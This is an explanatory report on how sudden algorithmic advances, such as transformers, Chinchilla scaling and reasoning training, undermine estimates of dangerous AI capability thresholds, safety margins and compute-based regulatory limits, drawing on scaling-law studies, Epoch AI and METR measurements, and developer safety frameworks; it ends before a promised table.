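# How well estimates of dangerous AI capability thresholds and safety margins survive sudden algorithmic advances

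## What do estimates of dangerous AI capability measure, and where can a new algorithm change them?

An estimate of dangerous AI capability is a judgement about how close AI systems are to abilities that could cause severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through the production of a biological weapon. Some estimates give a date or range of dates for when AI systems will cross a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a system could cause severe harm unless extra safeguards are in place. Others give the *safety margin*, the distance between what a system can do now and a capability threshold, measured in time, computation or test score. Both kinds usually assume that AI methods improve at a steady rate, but they don't always. An *algorithmic advance* is a change in architecture, training method or the way people use a model that gives more capability from the same computation.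 A single large advance can make even a careful estimate outdated before anyone revises it.

### Who makes the estimates, and what depends on them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, estimate their own safety margins. They set capability thresholds in advance, in a document called a safety framework, and test new models against them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual tests. The method that needs the fewest resources compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. If the new model is not clearly weaker, testers can check for a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to an attack, such as laboratory technique. In the most direct method, novices rehearse a long stretch of an attack, some with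 the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model helps.

Developers base decisions about safeguards and release on the results. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and stronger security. Another threshold covers AI that automates research, especially AI research, because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

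Outside bodies also make estimates. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Regulators mostly need a quantity they can measure before a model exists, so many proposals use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule or review applies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats compute thresholds as a first filter at best, and reports that developers themselves mostly use capability thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown by all frontier laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Deciding when such a slowdown should begin and how long it should last also requires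 an estimate of how far away the capability thresholds are.

### Measuring what goes in

*Training computation*, or training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers during training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of documents. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and *perplexity* is the same quantity on a different scale. In *post-training*, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, teach it to use tools, and apply *reasoning training*, which is reinforcement learning that teaches the model to work through problems at length before answering.

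*Scaling laws* are curves, fitted to many training runs, that relate pretraining loss to computation, model size and data. Because loss falls smoothly along these curves, a developer can predict the loss of a large run from small ones. But each curve applies to one training method, and a better method shifts or bends the curve. A developer also can't tell directly from a predicted loss whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack.

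Researchers compare different improvements by converting them into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance as much as the improvement does. If a new prompting technique lifts a model's score from 60 to 70, and reaching 70 without it would take five times the training compute, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. An advance is *scale-dependent* if its gain changes with the size of the training run, as it can, and the gain measured on small models will then be wrong for large ones.

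*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains from better algorithms. Under Anthropic's policy, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute in notable frontier training runs has grown around 4.5 times a year since 2010, and that effective compute from pretraining is growing more than 10 times a year. The algorithmic part is much harder to estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 for the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year.

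### Measuring what comes out

Effective compute describes inputs. Two other measures start from what models can do.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and then look for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

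$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues call false but adopt for simplicity. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI.

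METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time human experts need. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

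In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual error in its time horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The two output measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, and that this relationship explains 85% of the variation. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

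### The common form of the estimate

Most quantitative estimates reduce to one piece of arithmetic, whichever unit they use. Let $X_0$ be the present level of the measured quantity, $X^*$ the level that marks the danger, and $g$ the yearly growth rate of the quantity's logarithm. If growth is steady, the level after $t$ years is $X_0e^{gt}$. Setting this equal to $X^*$ and solving for the time gives

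$$T=\frac{\ln(X^*/X_0)}{g}$$

The forecast time to the threshold, $T$, is the safety margin divided by the growth rate of effective compute, where the margin is the number of factors of ten left before the threshold and the growth rate is the number gained each year. If the danger lies at 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the margin is three factors of ten and three years remain. Because the forecast is calculated from the margin, the two kinds of estimate share most of their weaknesses.

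A capability index already behaves like a logarithm, so the distance to a threshold can be found by subtraction. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. From October 2025, they projected a gain of 1.65 units by October 2028, corresponding to a time horizon of 17 weeks. They called this extrapolation naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. If a capability threshold were set at exactly that level, models would reach it in three years at the central rate, about 3.7 years at the slow end of the interval and 2.5 years at the fast end. That range reflects uncertainty about the slope of past progress but makes no allowance for a method that nobody had yet invented.

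### Where a new algorithm enters

The formula has three inputs, and an advance can change any of them. The numbers below are invented.

A new algorithm can immediately raise the present level, $X_0$. For example, a developer could fine-tune an existing model in a new way and have a better model the next week.

- Before: 1,000× to go, at 10× a year, takes 3 years.
- After: a method worth 10× leaves 100× to go, which takes 2 years.

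A method with compute-equivalent gain $k$ shortens the time to a threshold by $(\ln k)/g$, however far away the threshold is. Losing one year is a minor problem when the margin is ten years, but when the margin is only one year, it means the system has already reached the threshold.

An advance can also raise the growth rate, $g$, by opening a new line of improvement that developers then push along for years.

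- Before: 1,000× to go, at 10× a year, takes 3 years.
- After: 1,000× to go, at 100× a year, takes 1½ years.

Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10× to 100× a year counts as doubling the rate. Anthropic's policy uses the same convention, under which doubling a ninefold yearly scaleup gives an 81-fold one. Doubling the rate cuts the estimated time to every threshold by the same proportion, so the distant thresholds that look safest lose the most time.

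Reasoning training may be an example. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. But nobody can tell from a single new result whether it is a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which includes a model from November 2025, dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. Even with more than a year of later data, the date and cause of the change remain slightly uncertain.

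The growth rate can also change without any single algorithm causing it, when AI takes over part of the research. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the acceleration compounds, $g$ is no longer constant and the formula no longer holds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Her claim is conditional, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on assuming steady growth.

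Lastly, an advance can change how the measured quantity relates to the danger, so that the old level, $X^*$, no longer marks the threshold. For example, a developer who treats 80 points on a biology test as the danger mark could then be using the wrong score.

- Before: the best model scores 50 and scores rise by 10 a year, so 3 years remain.
- After: a new method makes a model dangerous at 60 points, so 1 year remains, while the chart still shows 3.

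A broken link is the worst of the three for anyone who relies on the estimate, because the scores don't reveal it. A jump in level or a change in slope eventually appears in the scores, but a broken link is found only if someone goes back and tests the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises that qualitatively new abilities, such as computer use or extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even when a model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

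Which input a new algorithm changes depends partly on the unit used to measure compute. Suppose a training method cuts the compute needed for any given ability by a factor of ten. Someone who tracks effective compute will record a tenfold rise in the present level. A regulator who counts physical FLOP will record no change, even though dangerous models now need only a tenth of the compute, so the regulator's limit will be too high until someone lowers it.

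### What makes an advance sudden

For these estimates, an advance is *sudden* when its gain arrives faster than people review the estimate, so suddenness depends partly on how often they review it. A method that goes from first experiment to working product in four months will surprise a developer who reviews its safety margins twice a year, but one who reviews them every month has time to react. The time needed for measurement limits how frequent these reviews can be. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that publication can come much later.

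The delay between discovering a new algorithm and using it gives people time to prepare for its effects. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computation to develop and validate a new method, and that some methods require training large models before anyone knows they work. After that, the delay depends on the kind of advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a better training algorithm can go straight into the next pretraining run, so the warning lasts about as long as it takes to prepare and finish that run. Post-training improvements give less warning. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs under 1% as much as the original training, and that a wide range of actors could apply such enhancements to a frontier model. Sometimes a rule or a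 shortage of computation keeps better methods from being used, and they accumulate into an *algorithmic overhang*. Capability can then jump when the rule or shortage ends.

A developer also gets the warning earlier than outsiders, because it knows about its own discovery from the first day, while they may see only a stronger model months later. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

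Even a developer can be late to recognize that its own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of its research below the doubling that defines its threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July 15, nearly four months earlier, had already crossed it, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not. According to the stock-market filings that Zinner (2026) examined in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic acknowledged on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this because the threshold counts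 as met when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. A developer that waits for benchmark scores to confirm a faster trend will act after the research that produced it is done. Acting on a forecast gains time but requires trusting the forecast, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's because it has not published the evidence behind it.

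## How much have single algorithmic advances been worth?

Most forecasts assume a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is an average over a decade in which researchers made many small changes to language models and a few large ones. If the small changes produced most of the gain, next year's progress will probably be similar to last year's, and a single new method can't change an estimate much. But the average is a poor guide to any particular year if most of the gain came from two or three large changes. The best experiments so far suggest that a few large changes produced most of the gain, though they rely on very small models and a long extrapolation.

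### The 22,000-fold estimate

The figure that later work argues over comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models on standard text collections and fitted a scaling law in which the publication date helps to explain the loss $L$. With $t$ for the years since a fixed starting date, it can be written as

$$L=A\,\big(N e^{\,g_N t}\big)^{-\alpha}+B\,\big(D e^{\,g_D t}\big)^{-\beta}$$

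Here $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and $D$ is the amount of training text. The growth rates $g_N$ and $g_D$ make each parameter and each piece of text worth a little more every year. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023 (later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023). Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so algorithms contributed the smaller share.

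Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. Their equation also spreads progress evenly over time, so the smooth trend is an assumption, not a finding. When they let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, they found a pronounced difference for 2017 and little for other years. That year, researchers introduced the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues did not take this as strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and they had too little data to detect a weaker one.

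*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more damaging objection. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some have better ones, and developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. The fit overstates progress if developers with better algorithms use less data because they can stay ahead without more, and understates it if they use more. Whitfill simulated efficiency improving by 45% a year. The fit estimated 93% a year when the correlation between data and unobserved algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

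Whitfill also roughly estimated the bias. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a value of around 0.37 for $\beta$, which governs how fast loss falls as data grows, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate $g_D$ equals the yearly proportional fall in the data term of the equation divided by $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ nine times too low makes progress look nine times too fast. Because growth compounds, dividing the yearly rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold total gain to only about 3-fold over the same years. This is less than researchers have since measured for the transformer alone, even at tiny scales, so the full correction must be too strong. Whitfill presented the estimate as a first pass and noted that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho nevertheless accepted the point in Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver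 of AI progress*, and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Taking a modern model apart

As a remedy, Whitfill suggested running experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) with *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate and trained again. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

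Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, saved 17%. Rotary encoding, a way of representing each word's position, gave 44%, and moving a normalization step earlier in each layer gave 87%. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. The optimizer AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as the older stochastic gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing a method report larger gains for it than later papers do.

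The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one step at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, the predicted gain was about 3.5-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The researchers attribute the gap to components being suited to the system around them. A modern car with a Model T engine would be worse than a Model T, so judging engines by that swap would overstate the newer engine's contribution. A forecaster who multiplies published gains together will overestimate the total in the same way.

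The changes tested in these experiments accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and changes that Gundlach and colleagues could only estimate from the literature accounted for less than another 10-fold. Multiplied together, they come to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different sizes. They trained transformers with up to about 29 million parameters, and LSTMs over a similar range of compute. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at the smallest scale to 29-fold at a larger one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

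The reason lies in the slopes of the two scaling curves. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the *reducible loss*, falls as a power of compute. Suppose it is $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method, trained with compute $C$, and $B\,C'^{-b}$ for the new one, trained with compute $C'$. The two models perform equally well when

$$A\,C^{-a}=B\,C'^{-b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C'=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/b}C^{a/b}$$

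The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

$$f(C)=\frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b}C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents $a$ and $b$ are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute as long as both power laws hold. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

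As an invented example of how this affects a small test, suppose that $a=0.06$ and $b=0.08$, so the gain grows as $C^{1/4}$, and that a developer measures a gain of 1.2 at $10^{17}$ FLOP.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | 0.67 |
| $10^{17}$ FLOP | 1.2 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 12 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 120 |

At $10^{16}$ FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, and a developer who tested it only there would probably drop it. At $10^{17}$ FLOP it looks like a minor tweak. At $10^{25}$ FLOP it matches the old method's performance with less than a hundredth of the compute. The saving is larger still for a developer who uses the full $10^{25}$ FLOP on the new method, because matching that model with the old method would take about $6\times10^{27}$ FLOP, or 590 times as much.

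Gundlach and colleagues identified another scale-dependent advance that involved no new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The rule put too much into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with *Chinchilla scaling*, which increases the two in roughly equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the old rule wasted. It gives almost no waste near $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 7-fold at $10^{23}$ FLOP and about 46-fold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, had anyone followed the old rule that far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that the error lasted two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

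The move from LSTMs to transformers and the move to Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured in logarithms so that successive gains add up. The other changes they covered, multiplied together, give a gain of less than 3-fold.

### How firm is the reconstruction?

Gundlach and colleagues have revised their numbers, and the table compares an earlier version of their paper with the current one. The earlier figure for 2017 compute comes from a summary in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026).

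| Quantity | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, smallest scale | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| The same changes, separate gains multiplied | 16.66× | 21.7× |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 compute | 91× | about 77× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The total fell by half, but the share barely changed. The earlier total was about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and the current one is less than a sixth. Better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and many small innovations could account for the rest of the 22,000, but the experiments did not test them.

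The total is fragile because it depends on extrapolating the curves about five orders of magnitude, from less than $10^{18}$ FLOP to around $10^{23}$. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction. With the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the progress across that range, so the evidence that the gains were concentrated is much stronger than the evidence for their size.

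Tuning is another weak point. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might scale more steeply, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues treated as independent of scale may also depend on it. Their transformer with 2017-era components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. They regard this difference as small, but if it persisted, the gain from these changes would roughly double between $10^{16}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP.

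Forethought argues that they also understated the scale dependence of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They credited these models with a constant 2-fold gain, but two other studies that Forethought cites found that the gain grows with compute. One put it at 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other at 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP. These estimates conflict, but either would add a third large advance to the list.

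Better data is the main alternative explanation for fast progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) crossed model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. It scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on one collection can't be compared fairly with loss on another. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data brought a 12.0-fold improvement over the period, and better model recipes brought a 3.7-fold improvement. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, well below the threefold yearly rate usually quoted from Ho and colleagues.

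The 3.7-fold figure supports Gundlach and colleagues on one point, that at small scale several years of changes to the transformer were worth much less than the transformer itself. The 12-fold figure fits their account less well, because data improved through many rounds of collecting and filtering, which looks more like steady progress. But the 12-fold gain might not carry over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity and benefit most from careful data selection, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. None of these experiments covers reasoning training, which may have produced the largest recent gain.

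### The experiment on a small GPT-2

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion about large advances in a different way. They first estimated gains from published results, then added five methods to scaled-down versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, described the work in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

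The team classified layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (which reorganizes a calculation to suit the chip) as independent of compute, and expected them to help at every scale. Together they gave a 3.5-fold gain in a model with about 50 million parameters, but only a 1.8-fold gain in a model with about 110 million. Josephson's post gives only the 3.5-fold figure.

Two methods that the team expected to help only at large scale did better in the larger model. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the others, went from a gain of 0.52, meaning that it nearly doubled the compute needed, to 0.96. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, went from 0.67 to 0.93. This is only weak evidence that the gains depend on scale, because two model sizes are too few to establish a curve and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, when a full run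 takes about 600,000. The sparse attention results also look inconsistent. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should have produced a gain above 1.

In these experiments the separate gains did nearly multiply. In the smaller model their product was about 3.7, and the measured combined gain was 3.5. Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to an old design, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put old parts into a modern one. The Model T comparison would predict this difference.

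For the transformer itself, the Chicago team relied on translation results from the paper that introduced it and arrived at 20- to 50-fold. Hernandez and Brown, in a 2020 analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, found 61-fold on one translation benchmark. The estimates for this one advance differ widely:

| Source | Basis | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to about 230 models | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
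| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation results | 20× to 50× |
| Hernandez and Brown | One translation benchmark, against a 2014 model | 61× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models | 7.9× to 29× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation to 2017 compute | about 77× |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the tasks and older models used for comparison, and some from scale. The lowest estimate is for the largest scale, $10^{25}$ FLOP, which seems odd if the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But Ho and colleagues' equation gave every transformer the same proportional reduction in loss, 4.6%, so the gain they calculated grew only slightly, from 6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2-fold at $10^{25}$.

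### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then spend seven years buying more computers without changing the algorithm. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a forecaster who compares each year's models with LSTMs will record a tenfold algorithmic improvement after the switch.

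Gundlach and colleagues used their own estimates to work through a similar case, an imagined series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they assumed a constant 2-fold advantage over those. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers shows how much the developers improved on the method they already had.

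Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the amount of compute at which it is measured. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought compared progress from 2017 to 2025 along the actual growth of frontier compute with progress at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the frontier, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at constant compute, doubling about every 13 months. The transformer again accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have slowed algorithmic progress too, by keeping developers away from the scales where the large gains appear.

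The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the performance level chosen for the comparison. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.7 months. A rate measured on an ability that models gained long ago may badly understate progress near the frontier, where dangerous abilities are likely to appear.

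### What a smooth average hides

In the reconstruction behind the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, the move to transformers was worth 846-fold and Chinchilla scaling nearly 10-fold, which leaves less than 3-fold for everything else over the eight years. A forecaster who saw only the average gain, about 3.5-fold a year, might wrongly expect new ideas to contribute a similar amount every year.

The two large advances improved frontier models in different ways. The transformer gave an immediate gain that grew as developers scaled it up, so it raised both the present level of capability and the growth rate in the forecasting formula. Chinchilla scaling was more like a correction. The old rule had wasted more compute with each larger training run, and developers could recover that loss in their next run by dividing the same compute differently.

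Scale dependence is easy to miss in observational data. In their later study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had too few models across different amounts of compute to test for it. Economic models of AI progress often omit it by treating capability as algorithm quality $A$ multiplied by training compute $T$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative in which capability is $\min(A,T)\cdot T$. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability stops rising at $T^2$ if compute stops growing. The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the simple product as conclusive. Epoch AI's review is more cautious because the evidence for scale dependence comes mainly from one set of small experiments, but it still counts both scale dependence and better data as important.

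Scale dependence also means that the longer a method goes undiscovered while compute grows, the bigger the jump when a developer first uses it. In an example from Forethought, an algorithm that would give a 3-fold gain if found today might give a 100-fold gain if found later, when training runs are larger.

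## Do limits set in compute, training loss or test scores still mark the same danger after a new method?

The advances that Gundlach, Ho and their colleagues measured all improved pretraining, but reasoning training takes place after pretraining. OpenAI released the first models that used it in September 2024, six weeks after the European Union's AI Act entered into force. Limits that had already been set in compute, loss or test scores were each meant to mark a certain level of danger, and we can check whether they still marked that level once reasoning training arrived.

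### What changed in late 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that began its answer straight away. It released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason, in September and the full version in December. In reasoning training, a developer gives the model problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model splits problems into steps, checks its results and drops approaches that fail. It also tends to do better the longer it works, so whoever runs it can raise its score by using more computation at the time of use.

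Epoch AI compared GPT-4o and o1 in a 2025 post written with Google DeepMind staff. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77% at a high effort setting. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%, so o1 made a tenth as many errors.

The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If OpenAI had spent that compute on more pretraining instead, the scores would hardly have changed. Gundlach and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, which means that 10% more compute lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%.

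Epoch AI called the compute figure a best guess and wasn't certain that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o. OpenAI's later figures for pretraining loss suggest that it had, because the two models have almost exactly the same loss. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides a cleaner comparison. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

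Some of o1's improvement comes from reasoning for longer when it answers, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of training. A regulator who counts only training compute will miss that part of the improvement.

### Compute thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. President Biden's 2023 executive order used $10^{26}$ as a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same number in its frontier AI act, which covers developers of models above that threshold. The act has been in force since January 2026 and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes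 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The arguments for using compute as a first filter are mostly practical. Developers allocate compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same at every company. Tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model and expert staff, so a regulator can't run them on every model. A compute threshold only has to identify the models that need closer examination. Epoch AI still expected the most capable models to come from the developers that use the most compute.

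The argument against compute limits is that the same amount of compute doesn't always mean the same danger. In January 2025, a few months after o1, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most frontier AI laws relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, while companies were turning to reasoning. It also cited growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling. The warning about reasoning has held up, but the suggestion that pretraining was stalling has not, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026.

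A change like the one from GPT-4o to o1 adds little training compute, so it barely affects whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with $8\times10^{25}$ FLOP and then adds the same share of reasoning training as o1 received. The total would be at most $8.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, still below California's threshold. The compute used in frontier training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate it increases by a tenth in about three weeks.

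Reasoning training's share of training compute has grown since then. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for it was rising tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute rose four- to fivefold a year. Starting from a 10% share for reasoning training, those rates would make the two equal within four to seven months. Reasoning training would then add much more to a simple sum of pretraining and post-training compute. But that sum still counts every operation equally, and an operation used for reasoning training can add far more capability than one used for pretraining.

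Other work can fall outside the sum altogether:

- In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Regulators typically count only the small model's own training.
- Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget. The EU counts such compute, but the revoked US order did not.
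- Tools such as web search and a programming environment raise what a finished model can do without any further training.

Parameter count is no better as a guide to capability across model generations. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scores 129 on the Epoch AI index. Google's Gemma 4, released less than two years later with 31 billion parameters, scores 142.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

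A fixed compute threshold would go out of date even if nobody found another method as powerful as reasoning training. If efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ FLOP today will take

$$C(t)=C_0\,r^{-t}$$

after $t$ years. Ho and colleagues put $r$ at about six in their study of benchmarks, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table starts from a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today.

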